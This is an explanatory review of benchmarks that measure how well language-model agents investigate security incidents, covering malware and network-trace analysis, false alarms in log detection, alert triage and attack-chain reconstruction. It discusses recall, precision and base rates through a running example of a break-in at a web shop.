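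Cadet and colleagues asked models to identify the infected machine's address, name and user, the site that started the infection, and the attacker's control servers in each of four malware infections. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 found every answer in the reference solutions. Llama 3.1, which ran on the researchers' own hardware, had a recall of 95 per cent, GPT-5.2 had 85 per cent, and the weakest models had 75 per cent. An analysis cost 12 cents with Claude and 0.8 cents with DeepSeek. Recall measures only how many of the correct answers a model found, so adding wrong answers did not lower its score. When asked for suspicious external addresses in one case, GPT-5.2 listed seven, including the victim's own internal address.

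The system also reconstructed an attack on a Windows network from a security exercise. Llama 3.1 worked through the logs in three segments of about five minutes each and reported 22 of the attacker's 26 steps, with no false ones. Recall averaged 82 per cent across the segments. The attacker had used an ordinary account to request a digital certificate in the administrator's name. The name on the request and the account that received the certificate appeared in separate records, each of which looked legitimate by itself. The model detected the mismatch and identified it as the way the attacker had gained the administrator's rights.

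However, the researchers developed their queries for these types of attack and checked them against known attack data. A new type of attack would need a new query, and without one the evidence may never reach the model. In the Windows exercise, the model received all nine summaries produced by the nine queries, so the retrieval step had nothing to select. The good result therefore supports the query library but doesn't show whether retrieval works.

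### Dividing the work among several agents

A long investigation can fill the context window even if each search result is short, because the agent's own notes accumulate. De Santis, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *CFA-Bench*. They attacked 13 kinds of software in a laboratory and recorded the network traffic of 20 incidents. The agent had to name the software, judge whether it was vulnerable and whether the attack had succeeded, and give the flaw's number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of known flaws. It could search the web and open packets (the small units in which networks carry data) one at a time.

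With GPT-4o, the simplest agent identified the CVE in 14.3 per cent of runs. A second version, which also summarised its work at every step, identified it in 7.5 per cent. A third, which also separated reasoning from acting, never identified it. The second and third versions wrote more text and ran out of context more often, which ended the run.

In *CyberSleuth*, Fumero, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the same 20 incidents to develop a better agent for attacks on web services. The agent works from the network trace, a copy of the data that passed between server and client. Unlike an access log, a trace includes request bodies and complete responses. If the shop had kept a readable trace, the investigator could have seen which passwords the attacker tried and what the script returned. The researchers also collected the applications' own logs, but these contained evidence of the attack itself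 in only 9 of 30 incidents.

CyberSleuth keeps the instructions and the latest actions in the context window and stores older findings in a database as short summaries with embeddings. At each step, the software retrieves the ten findings most relevant to what the agent is doing.

Fumero and colleagues compared three architectures. The Single Agent receives a list of all packets and chooses which ones to open. The Tshark Expert Agent receives a shorter list of connections and sends requests in plain English to a second agent, which turns them into commands for tshark, a program for analysing traffic. In the Flow Reporter Agent, a second agent first reads the connections and writes a report. The main agent works from this report and web searches, and cannot go back to the trace.

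They ran each architecture three times on the 20 incidents with GPT-4o, the model that the CFA-Bench agent had used:

| Agent | Software identified | CVE identified | Outcome judged correctly | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA-Bench, simplest version | 42% | 14% | 13% | 13.3 |
| Single Agent | 45% | 28% | 47% | 18.1 |
| Tshark Expert Agent | 58% | 35% | 48% | 11.3 |
| Flow Reporter Agent | 67% | 45% | 62% | 5.5 |

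The Single Agent's gain over CFA-Bench came from better memory and web search. The Tshark Expert Agent often failed because the main agent made vague requests such as "explore the HTTP traffic". In one run on a path traversal attack against Apache, the second agent found the `../` requests and the stolen files but not the name of the software. The main agent then searched the web for directory traversal in general and blamed a flaw in a Cisco product. In another run on the same incident, the second agent reported the version, Apache 2.4.49, and the main agent found the right CVE.

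The Flow Reporter Agent avoids these exchanges, but its second agent still has to fit the traffic into its window. Fumero (2025), in *Design, Implementation and Evaluation of LLM-based Agents for Forensic Analysis*, the master's thesis behind the system, first tried chunks with a running report and found that long connections full of web-page code distracted the model. The later version gives each connection a share of a fixed token budget in proportion to the square root of its length:

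share of connection *i* = budget × √(length of *i*) / (sum of the square roots of all lengths)

Suppose the budget is 110,000 tokens and the two connections are 1,000,000 and 10,000 tokens long. The square roots of their lengths are 1,000 and 100, so the long connection gets 100,000 tokens and the short one gets 10,000, enough to read it in full. If the budget were shared in proportion to length, the short one would get only about 1,100. The agent reads the beginning and end of a long connection and skips the middle, so it misses any evidence there. It also reads only the contents of connections, and it can't tell from those alone whether the server cut the connection. That information can be necessary to determine whether an attack on a remote-login service worked.

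With the Flow Reporter design, the choice of model made a large difference. GPT-4o identified the CVE in 45 per cent of runs, o3 in 48, Llama 4 Maverick in 53, Kimi K2 in 63, DeepSeek R1 in 67 and GPT-5 in 68. Of the rise from 14 to 68 per cent, 31 points came with the new design and 23 with a newer model. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are better evidence about the designs than about what current models can do.

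The attack succeeded in 14 of the 20 incidents, so an agent that always answered "succeeded" would score 70 per cent on outcomes. Every design scored lower than that with GPT-4o, while GPT-5 reached 78 per cent.

Because the researchers had used the 20 incidents to improve the agent, they tested it on ten new ones with flaws published in 2025. With GPT-5, it identified the CVE in 80 per cent of them and judged the outcome correctly in 90 per cent. Only half of these attacks had succeeded, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50 per cent. Each incident cost about 25 cents. But the ten incidents involve only five different flaws, and their traces contain only 19 to 135 packets each. The largest trace in the original 20 has 9,978. With GPT-4o, the agent never found the CVE in the five hardest of those 20, most of which had heavy traffic. The new incidents are therefore a fair test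 of how the agent handles unfamiliar flaws, but they barely test how it handles too much data.

Fumero and colleagues also asked 25 volunteers to rate reports on four of the new incidents. The average scores were 4.33 out of 5 for completeness, 4.23 for usefulness and 4.31 for logical coherence. Some of the raters were students, and only five rated their own expertise as high, although the researchers describe the group as experts. The reports came from o3 and DeepSeek R1. The agent had solved all four incidents, so the ratings don't show whether readers would notice a wrong report.

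The largest simplification is that the traces contain only traffic between the attacker and the service. Someone had already removed all other traffic, which is much of the work on a real server. The trace also had to be unencrypted, and the attacker skipped the scanning phase and went straight to a known flaw. The shop's faulty download page is part of its own application, so there would be no CVE to find. Two further tests partly address the filtering problem. On ten recordings of harmless browsing, the agent reported no attack, though it flagged two sessions in which the testers had deliberately mistyped passwords. With new instructions, it also analysed ten malware recordings that included ordinary background traffic, and identified the victim correctly in nine.

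### Evidence the model has but does not use

A larger context window doesn't guarantee a better investigation, because a model may not use the right record even if it receives it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports tests of five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Performance fell by 13.9 to 85 per cent as the input grew, although the models could retrieve all the relevant information and the input was well within their stated limits. It fell even when blank space replaced the irrelevant text.

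Similar failures occurred in the security tests. In CyberSleuth, Llama 4 Maverick's web searches returned the correct CVE in 80 per cent of runs, but in about 30 per cent of those runs it chose a different entry, often a nearly identical one. In the malware case, GPT-5.2 kept naming the computer's own account as the user. Giving it more summaries did not correct the mistake, although Claude and DeepSeek found the right name with only three.

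Extra evidence can also mislead an agent. Fumero added a third agent to read and report on the application logs. GPT-4o then scored higher on the software, the CVE and the outcome, though it took more steps and cost more. GPT-5 got better at naming the software, but its CVE score fell from 68 to 65 per cent and its outcome score from 78 to 68 per cent. The first drop is about two runs in 60 and could easily be chance, while the second is six runs. Fumero suggests that GPT-5 gave too little weight to the clear signs in the network traffic because most of the logs contained no sign of the attack. The shop's login log also has no entry for the upload, but only because it does not record uploads.

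As one remedy, the study of context length proposes having the model first repeat the relevant evidence and then answer from this shorter text. Fumero suggests letting the agent explicitly set aside logs that contain nothing useful.

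## Finding the malicious events without false alarms

An agent that can read or query the logs still has to decide which events belong to an attack. Nearly all events are harmless, so most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it misclassifies very few events.

Suppose a log has 100,000 lines, of which 20 are malicious. A detector catches 95 per cent of the malicious lines and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It raises 19 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so its precision is 19 out of 119, or 16 per cent. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each false alarm would need almost 17 hours to dismiss them all.

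The general formula is:

precision = recall × *b* / (recall × *b* + false-positive rate × (1 − *b*))

Here *b* is the base rate, the share of all lines that are malicious, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless lines that the detector flags. Catching all 20 malicious lines would raise precision only to 17 per cent. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current value would instead raise precision to 66 per cent.

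Real base rates can be even lower. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from a working security operations centre (the team that monitors an organisation's systems), where only 0.01 per cent of network alerts came from true attacks.

### Judging logs chunk by chunk

AuditBench, by Anand and colleagues at Google and two American universities, measures how often models raise false alarms on operating-system logs. The team recorded 25 scenarios on its own machines and took 26 from OpTC, a public DARPA collection that includes staged attacks. Fifteen of the 51 scenarios contain only harmless activity. The model is given one of four tasks: judging whether an alert points to a real attack, or finding persistence mechanisms, data theft or lateral movement (connections that let an attacker control further machines).

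Five models from 2025 read the logs in chunks and rated suspicious activity as low, medium or high. Only a high rating counted as an alarm. On the alert task, a model earned one true positive for an attack scenario if it flagged any chunk of it, while every chunk it flagged in a harmless scenario counted as a separate false positive. The OpTC scenarios gave these results:

| Model | Attack scenarios flagged | Harmless chunks flagged | F1 |
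|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 | 0.08 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 | 0.45 |

The two Gemini models' perfect recall means little because a flag on any chunk counts. A program that flagged 80 per cent of chunks at random would almost certainly score five out of five as well. GPT-5 did much better, but its 12 false alarms are still a lot because the 145 harmless chunks cover less than seven minutes of activity. The test is harder than an ordinary day's logs in one respect, because the researchers built half of the ten harmless OpTC scenarios around activity that an existing detector had wrongly flagged.

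On the other three tasks, the model has to identify the malicious activity itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all four persistence mechanisms in the OpTC logs but raised 34 false alarms. Because those logs have 64,234 lines, its false-positive rate was only 0.05 per cent, but its precision was about 11 per cent. GPT-5 found three of the four with three false alarms. Both GPT models found the two data thefts without any false alarms. Lateral movement was the hardest task. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most malicious connections, seven of 19, with 30 false alarms. GPT-5 found one.

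### Log format, prompt and model size

Anand and colleagues also tested whether a shorter log format helps. They used software to convert the raw logs into a list of links, each naming a program, its action and the target of that action. This shrank the three-minute log from 1,782,760 lines to 3,189. Llama 4 Maverick scored higher with the short format on all four tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well with the raw logs on every task, and its F1 for persistence fell from 1.00 to 0.47 with the short format. The format also changed which mistakes the models made. Of the 75 false alarms they raised in scenarios available in both formats, only one occurred in both.

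A more specific prompt usually reduced false alarms. The researchers' second prompt defined each task more precisely, gave examples of attacker behaviour and listed common harmless activity to ignore, such as creating temporary files. With the short format, GPT-5 mini's F1 rose from 0.12 to 0.58 on persistence and from 0.12 to 0.62 on data theft. Part of this gain may not carry over to new logs, because the researchers wrote the second prompt after studying false alarms from some of the test scenarios. The second prompt also didn't help every model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 on the alert task fell from 0.22 to 0.13.

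Larger models had no consistent advantage. On the researchers' own recordings in the short format, the best small model beat the best large one on three of the four tasks, but with raw logs the best large model did better on three of four. Most of these comparisons rest on five attacks or fewer, so they don't establish that small models are as good, but they suggest that a team should try several models on its own logs before paying for the largest.

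### What sets off a false alarm

Most false alarms were each raised by only one or two of the five models. Anand and colleagues examined the 19 that at least four models shared. In 18, the models' explanations relied heavily on the names of files, programs or scheduled tasks. For example, models treated a harmless scheduled task called `clear_logs` as an attempt to destroy evidence. In 17, the models cited the sequence of events, such as one program starting another. Four of the 19 were hard to judge without knowing more about the organisation, because they involved actions such as switching off a system integrity check.

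A model that relies on names could make both kinds of mistake on the shop's server. It could flag an administrator's nightly script because it is called `dump_customers.php`, and miss the attacker's `badge.php` because the name sounds like part of the staff pages. `badge.php` is suspicious because it arrived through the upload page minutes after a series of password guesses and then ran commands.

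Different models mostly make different mistakes, so a harness could require two or more to agree before raising an alarm. This would remove many false alarms, but not those that most models share.

### The same model on different machines

*HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on operating-system records from nine datasets. Software extracts the records from the period of the attack and from an equally long period before and after it. The model picks out suspicious commands, and the software adds the programs, files and connections linked to them. The model then uses this material to describe the attack and list the suspicious items. It does this three times, and a majority vote decides the result.

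The results show how strongly precision depends on the base rate:

| Data | Malicious events | Model | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NodLink HW17 | 16 of 481 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.5% | 0.40 |
| NodLink HW17 | 16 of 481 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.65% | 0.70 |
| DARPA E5 CADETS | 18 of 83,323 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46% | 0.009 |
| DARPA E5 CADETS | 18 of 83,323 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07% | 0.28 |

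Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged harmless items about ten times as often on the NodLink machine as on the DARPA one, but its NodLink alarms were far more likely to be right because malicious events were much more common there. Precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the base rate of malicious events in the data.

High precision can also hide missed attacks. On another set of DARPA data, with 64 malicious events, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 1.00. Sun and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines true and false positives with true and false negatives. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. When harmless events vastly outnumber malicious ones, it is close to the square root of precision times recall. GPT-4.1's MCC was 0.25, which implies a recall of about 0.06, or four of the 64 events.

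Sun and colleagues call models such as Claude Opus 4.6 conservative because they raise few false alarms even on difficult data. They class Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 as over-sensitive. Using a vote among three runs instead of a single run helped the less stable models most, and further runs added little. Asking a model to review its own answer had mixed effects. In one set-up, GPT-5.2's MCC rose from 0.51 to 0.68, while Claude's fell.

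One of the DARPA attacks resembles the break-in at the shop. The web server NGINX wrote a file with a random name, `vUgefal`, to the folder for temporary files. The file then ran as a program and read the system's list of user accounts. Claude Opus 4.6 picked this program out from routine mail, login and maintenance activity and concluded that the attacker had probably come in through the web server. The analysis took 28 seconds and cost 16 cents. However, someone who knew when the attack happened had to select the right period of logs, whereas a detector on a live server would have to search all the other hours too. Sun and colleagues conclude that current models are better suited to sorting and investigating alerts than to detecting attacks.

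### Starting from an alert

An alert gives a time, a machine or an account, so the agent has far fewer events to consider. The simplest task is to decide whether the alert is real. SIABench, the test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, has 135 such cases. The researchers ran two widely used intrusion detectors, Snort and Suricata, on recorded network traffic, then gave the model one alert at a time with the recording.

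| Model | Real attacks recognised | False alerts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 of 55 | 80 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 of 55 | 73 of 80 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 of 55 | 68 of 80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 of 55 | 46 of 80 |

A model with these error rates could be useful as a second check. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed the 119 alarms from the 100,000-line log with the same error rates, it would keep about 19 true alarms and 9 false ones, raising precision from 16 to 68 per cent. This assumes that the first detector's false alarms are no harder for the model to judge than the false alerts in the test.

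The model would need to be much better to filter all of a busy centre's alerts. In SIABench, 41 per cent of the alerts are real. If only one alert in 10,000 were real, a model that wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of false alerts would pass on about 100 false alerts for every real one. GPT-5 wrongly confirmed none of the 80 false alerts in SIABench, but 80 are too few to distinguish an error rate of zero from one of 1 per cent.

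SIABench also has 25 full investigations with 229 questions. The researchers rewrote leading questions. Instead of asking which address scanned the network, they ask whether there is evidence of a scan and, if so, where it came from. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82 per cent of the questions correctly in an average investigation, but got every question right in only 8 of the 25. An early failure often caused later ones. For example, a model that failed to extract a malicious document from the traffic could not answer questions about its contents.

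One group of four SIABench investigations covers the logs of a compromised server, the logs of a decoy machine and two phishing cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 94 per cent of the questions in the three easy investigations and 55 per cent in the harder one. GPT-5 scored 86 and 64 per cent. This group is SIABench's closest test of reading a web server's logs, but four cases are too few to rank the models.

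Newer models score very well when questions guide them through an incident. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on a public competition by the software company Splunk, in which participants investigate a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9 per cent of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1, GPT-5.6 Sol 91.4 and Claude Fable 5 88.4. More searching did not by itself raise scores. DeepSeek V4 Flash made 4,450 tool calls in total and scored 73 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 603.

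These scores overstate how well the models would do on a new incident. For 23 of the 31 questions, the agent received findings from earlier questions, and it got a hint after each wrong answer. The competition data has also been public for years, and Kassianik and colleagues found that some models could answer a substantial share of the questions without looking at the logs.

### When harmless activity looks like an attack

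*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, November 2026) gives the agent less help. The researchers, who work for the security company Legion Security, simulated a healthcare company with more than 300 employees and 600,000 recorded events, then added one of 74 attacks. The agent starts with an alert that contains little more than a time and an email address, and has to find the rest. The simulation also includes harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as late-night work, logins from abroad, large file transfers and clusters of failed logins.

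With GPT-5.5, five agent designs found between 82 and 88 per cent of the attackers' addresses, domains and links (recall), and between 61 and 72 per cent of those they reported were right (precision). Newer or different models also missed some and raised false alarms. In the simplest design, GPT-5.6 Terra had a recall of 79 per cent and a precision of 75 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 82 and 56 per cent. When a coordinator divided the work among specialist agents, Claude Opus 4.7's recall rose to 99 per cent but its precision fell to 40 per cent.

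When Amouyal and colleagues tripled the number of events, the precision of one design fell only from 0.69 to 0.65. It would have fallen to about 0.43 if false alarms had tripled as well. This is probably because an agent following an alert never judges most of the log. It looks up the affected person, then the addresses and files connected with them, so it rarely comes across extra activity elsewhere in the company.

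The agents had more trouble with attacks in which no single event looks wrong. When a departing employee downloaded large numbers of files, the agents found only 50 to 66 per cent of the relevant events. They also did poorly on invoice fraud spread over several weeks. The shop's logs contain a mild version of this problem, because the successful login as `mhale` would look ordinary without the failed guesses just before it.

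### Searching without an alert

The Cyber Defense Benchmark requires AI agents to search raw Windows logs for malicious events without an alert. Chona and colleagues built its 26 attack campaigns from recordings of 105 of 106 attack procedures. Each campaign's malicious events are among 75,000 to 135,000 records. The answer key comes from Sigma rules, which describe suspicious log entries in a public format.

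A model must find at least half of the malicious events for every ATT&CK tactic to pass. None of the five models passed, and no run found every event. Claude Opus 4.6, which found 3.8 per cent of events overall, reached the threshold on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four did not reach it on any.

A larger trial covered 11 models and more than 880 runs. According to the security conference Black Hat MEA, each run allowed 50 queries. Claude Opus 4.6 found 4.5 per cent of the malicious events at an average cost of $17.98 per run, GPT-5 found 2.2 per cent for $1.07, and Gemini 3 Flash found 1.4 per cent for $0.19. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* reports that Opus 4.6 remained the best even with Claude Opus 4.7 in the trial.

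Some models treated the task as complete and stopped with queries left. An open search gives no sign that it is finished, because the number of malicious events is unknown to the agent. A harness could reject a report until the agent had searched for every tactic, though this would use more queries and could add false alarms.

The benchmark counts each malicious event, and one attack can leave hundreds of records, so the low scores do not mean that the models missed 95 per cent of the attacks. If the password guessing at the shop had left 500 lines, an agent that reported the successful login and two of the failures would have told the defender what happened but found less than 1 per cent of the events. Even so, an agent that misses whole tactics, as all of these did, is unsafe to rely on alone.

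The benchmark's makers also have a commercial interest in the result. Ambuj Kumar, who co-wrote the paper, is chief executive of Simbian, which sells AI agents for security operations and threat hunting. Simbian argues that models need a sophisticated harness, and SecurityBrief quotes the company as saying that its own harness reaches 95 per cent accuracy at customers' sites. That figure does not come from the benchmark, so it cannot be compared with the 3.8 per cent.

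Chen, Huo and colleagues (2026) also report that open searches are difficult. In *CyberClear*, they gave agents 450 sets of logs without any clues, and even advanced multi-agent systems struggled. In APTInvestBench, which falls between the two kinds of search, Wang and colleagues give the agent three leads, one from the attack and two from harmless activity, without saying which is which. On average, eleven models retrieved enough evidence to establish 44 per cent of the attacker's actions that the logs could support. In one successful case, the agent started from a web request, followed the client's address to a later request for `error2.aspx`, and used the operating-system logs to show that the web server had created that file.

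The tests use different logs, models and scoring rules, so the gap between 94 per cent on guided questions and 4 per cent in an open search does not measure how much an alert helps. But the LEGION result and the design of the tasks both suggest that a starting point matters a great deal. On the shop's server, a simple rule could provide one by raising an alert when, for example, a login succeeds right after failures on several accounts.

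### What applies to web-server logs

Most of these tests use operating-system logs, and some of their findings don't apply to web server access logs. The short format in AuditBench links programs to the files and connections they use, which an access log doesn't record. Lateral movement and most persistence mechanisms also leave little or no trace in an access log. The false-positive rates don't apply either, because a web request gives a model different information from a line about a program opening a file.

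The base-rate calculation applies to any log, and it is a reason to judge whole clients or sessions instead of single lines. If the 100,000 lines came from 2,000 clients, one of them an attacker, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent per client would produce about two false alarms instead of 100. The tendency to react to names probably carries over to web logs too, since web addresses are full of them. A prompt for the shop's logs could therefore list the site's real scripts and regular crawlers, as the better AuditBench prompt listed harmless activity.

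Web logs are also difficult because any public web server receives automated attack attempts, most of which fail. Eleven of the shop's access-log lines came from the attacker, but only four record something that worked: the theft of `staff.csv`, the login, the upload and the call to `badge.php`. If an agent raised an alarm for every attempt, each alarm would be correct, but the four important lines would be hard to find among them.

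*SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell how far an attack got. The researchers ran 29 attack scenarios and recorded application logs, operating-system logs and network traffic. Each model received short extracts known to belong to an attack and decided whether each one showed preparation, execution or a result, or too little evidence to tell. The best of eight models was right in 44 per cent of 216 cases, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

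In one example, a request containing the command `cat /etc/passwd`, which prints a system's list of user accounts, received status code 200. The operating-system log shows that the command ran, and the network traffic shows that lines from the file went back to the client. An agent with only the application log should say that it cannot tell whether the attack worked.

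## Putting the events in order and tying them to evidence

After finding the malicious events, an agent still has to group them into steps, put the steps in order and cite evidence for each one. It can make mistakes even when it has all the evidence. In one case, GPT-5.5 retrieved every relevant record of an email fraud and cited each one for the right step, but it put a password-guessing attack before two suspicious logins instead of after them.

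The case comes from DiagChain, which Liu and colleagues published in August 2026 to find the stage at which a reconstruction goes wrong. ExCyTIn-Bench tests whether an agent can follow connections between alerts. In CyberClear, which Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, agents draw the whole attack as a graph.

### How DiagChain builds its cases

Liu and colleagues started with 23 recordings: 13 attacks on Linux systems, the eight incidents in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, and two days of Windows events from a public dataset about the hacking group APT29. They made three versions of each, for a total of 69 cases. The clean version contains little besides evidence of the attack. The noisy version adds samples of other activity, and the raw version covers a wider stretch of the original log. For an attack on GeoServer, software that serves maps over the web, the clean version has two evidence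 cards, the noisy one has 14, and the raw one has 258. Even the raw versions are much easier to search than a live server's logs, because the researchers took them from around the attack and capped their size.

A step in the answer keys is one attacker operation in the Linux cases, one alert in the *ExCyTIn-Bench* cases and one event in the Windows cases. The keys contain 849 steps, made up of 283 different steps in three versions each. The shortest chain has two steps and the longest has 68.

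One of the researchers compared every answer key with its source and found nothing to correct, but nobody repeated the check independently. Some of the divisions between steps are debatable. For example, the GeoServer key counts sending a malicious database query and the server's evaluation of it as separate steps, although the same two records support both and an agent that reported them as one step would have described the same attack.

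The source attacks are public, so a model might remember them from training. In a separate check on 15 cases, five models given no evidence produced nothing that matched the answer keys. The same models produced partly correct chains when given evidence in which the researchers had disguised names and addresses. The models therefore needed the evidence, but training on these attacks may also have helped them.

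### Five measures

All five measures compare the identifiers of evidence cards, so an agent's wording doesn't affect its score.

Retrieval coverage measures how much of the attack the agent had a chance to report:

retrieval coverage = steps for which the agent saw at least one supporting card / all steps with supporting cards

Grouping F1 measures whether the agent put the right cards together. For each card, the software compares the group of cards in the agent's step with the group in the answer key:

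precision for a card = cards in both groups / cards in the agent's group

recall for a card = cards in both groups / cards in the key's group

The software averages precision and recall over all cards and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Merging two steps lowers precision, and splitting one step lowers recall.

To measure order and evidence, the software first matches the agent's steps with those in the key. It pairs each step with at most one other, choosing the pairs that share the most cards in total. It leaves out steps that share no cards with any possible match.

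ordering accuracy = pairs of matched steps in the same order as in the key / all pairs of matched steps

With *m* matched steps, there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs. If only one step matches, the score is 1, and if none match, it is 0.

Evidence grounding F1 measures how well the citations agree within the matched steps. For each match, it is:

grounding F1 = 2 × cards cited in both steps / (cards in the agent's step + cards in the key's step)

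The final score is the average over all matches.

The attribution gap measures how much relevant evidence the agent saw but left out of its answer, so a lower score is better:

attribution gap = relevant cards seen but not cited / relevant cards seen

None of these measures is enough alone. An agent that reported only the first and last steps of a ten-step attack would have perfect ordering accuracy if it put them in the right order. An agent that saw only one relevant card and cited it would have no attribution gap.

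### Where the reconstructions fail

Liu and colleagues tested five models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, for six configurations in all. Each agent had up to 15 turns per case and received up to 32 cards per search. The researchers then assigned every step in the answer keys to the first failure that applied:

| Model | Evidence not seen | Seen but not cited | Only partly cited | Wrong order | No failure |
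|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 5.8% | 9.2% | 30.6% | 39.6% |
| GLM-5.2 with reasoning | 16.6% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 40.8% | 28.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.7% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 36.4% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.6% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 33.0% | 20.3% |
| Qwen-3-32b | 22.4% | 39.2% | 8.7% | 13.4% | 16.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 19.7% | 43.6% | 7.2% | 18.0% | 11.5% |

Qwen-3-32b and Llama 4 Scout, the two smaller models, mostly failed by leaving out evidence they had already seen. In each of the six cases with 47 or 68 steps, Llama 4 Scout submitted only three. The larger models kept more of the evidence but often put it in the wrong order.

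Agents that saw more evidence did not always give much better answers. In an average case, GPT-5.5 saw 84.5 per cent of the relevant evidence and cited 61.9 per cent in its steps, while GLM-5.2 without reasoning saw 67.1 per cent and cited 59.8 per cent.

The 39.6 per cent figure makes GPT-5.5's reconstructions look worse than they were, because a step counts as wrongly ordered if it belongs to just one wrongly ordered pair. In the email fraud, GPT-5.5 put 34 of 36 pairs in the right order, an ordering accuracy of 94.4 per cent, but one misplaced step made three of the nine steps count as wrongly ordered. Across the long chains, its average ordering accuracy was between 90 and 97 per cent, depending on the version of the logs.

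The citation rule is also strict. A step fails if the agent leaves out any supporting card it has seen, although the instructions were to prefer one main card and at most two others per step. In chains of up to five steps, 48 per cent of GPT-5.5's steps failed because it cited only part of the evidence. Some of those steps probably cited enough evidence to convince an analyst.

### Retrieving connected records

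A keyword search can miss a relevant record because the record uses different words from the query. DiagChain's search method, which Liu and colleagues call Evidence-Centric Retrieval-Augmented Generation (ECRAG), therefore also follows connections between records:

1. It ranks the cards by TF-IDF, a measure of word similarity that gives more weight to rare words, and takes the top eight as starting points.
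2. It adds cards that share an account, address, file or other item with a starting point, along with the records immediately before and after each starting point in the same log.
3. It ranks all these cards again and returns the best 32, in the order in which they appear in each log.

The second ranking adds four numbers:

score = word similarity + word overlap + bonus for exact names in the query + bonus for signs of an attack

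Word similarity and word overlap each add at most 1 to a record's score, but the bonus for signs of an attack can reach 3, and a prominent alert alone adds 2. An alert can therefore outrank a record that matches the query much better. This helps when detectors have already flagged the important events, but it can help less with an ordinary access log, which contains no alerts.

On the shop's server, a search for the upload could reveal the attacker's address, which could then lead to the earlier login. But ECRAG does not merge different logs into one timeline, so the agent has to work out the order of events across them. DiagChain doesn't test whether an agent can correct a clock error like the one in the shop's login log, because its software converts timestamps to a common format beforehand.

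Liu and colleagues ran GLM-5.2 on 12 cases in three set-ups to measure how much the harness helps. The full harness adds a draft of the attack chain that the agent revises as it works, along with checks on the evidence for each step.

| Set-up | Retrieval coverage | Grouping F1 | Ordering accuracy | Grounding F1 | Attribution gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without ECRAG | 0.824 | 0.578 | 0.784 | 0.559 | 0.402 |
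| Model with ECRAG | 0.863 | 0.565 | 0.764 | 0.573 | 0.306 |
| Full harness | 0.817 | 0.519 | 0.943 | 0.610 | 0.054 |

ECRAG alone reduced the attribution gap but did not improve the order. The full harness raised ordering accuracy from 0.784 to 0.943 and cut the gap from 0.402 to 0.054, although grouping got worse. The gap probably shrank because the agent records its findings in the draft as it goes, instead of having to remember them all at the end. The researchers added the draft and the checks together, so the experiment cannot show which part of the harness made the difference. They also ran each case only once, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

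Larger budgets helped less. On 24 cases, Liu and colleagues varied the number of cards per search from 1 to 64. Going from 32 to 64 cards raised retrieval coverage from 74 to 85 per cent, but the attribution gap grew from 12 to 21 per cent and grounding fell slightly. Raising the limit from 15 to 25 turns increased coverage from 74 to 82 per cent, but ordering accuracy fell from 94 to 89 per cent. Average token use per case rose from 93,000 to 130,000. The agent used few of the extra turns to search, averaging 3.3 searches with the 15-turn limit and 4.3 with the 25-turn limit.

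### Following a trail between alerts

*ExCyTIn-Bench* tests agents on single facts rather than whole attack chains. Its logs come from a fictional company, Alpine Ski House, where the researchers simulated eight attacks modelled on real ones. For each attack, they built an investigation graph that connects every alert to the accounts, addresses, files and other items named in it. Two alerts that share an account are therefore two links apart.

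Software picks two alerts in the graph, and a language model writes a question that describes the first and asks for an item connected to the second. One question describes a login from an anonymous address and asks for the identifier of the account involved in a suspicious email rule. The reference solution uses the address to find the user, then looks up that user's identifier. GPT-4o reached the same answer by a much longer route through the email logs.

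The researchers used 589 of the 7,542 questions for testing. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. A wrong answer can still earn partial reward if it contains items from the path to the solution:

partial reward = sum of 0.4^*d* over the intermediate items in the answer

Here *d* is the number of solution steps between the item and the final answer. The last item before the answer earns 0.4, the one before that 0.16, and so on. The software checks only the submitted answer for these items, so an agent that followed most of the path but submitted only a wrong account name would earn nothing.

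Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest average reward, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.487. These averages include partial rewards, so they are not the share of questions answered correctly. No model in the comparison is newer than November 2025, so current models may do better.

The number of attempts behind a score matters. GPT-4o set an earlier record of 56.3 per cent using the best prompting methods. It had up to three attempts per question, and only the attempt with the highest reward counted. An investigator could not choose an attempt this way without already knowing the answer. Microsoft (2025) reported in October that new models came close to this score but did not surpass it. Claude Opus 4.5 later beat it with a single attempt.
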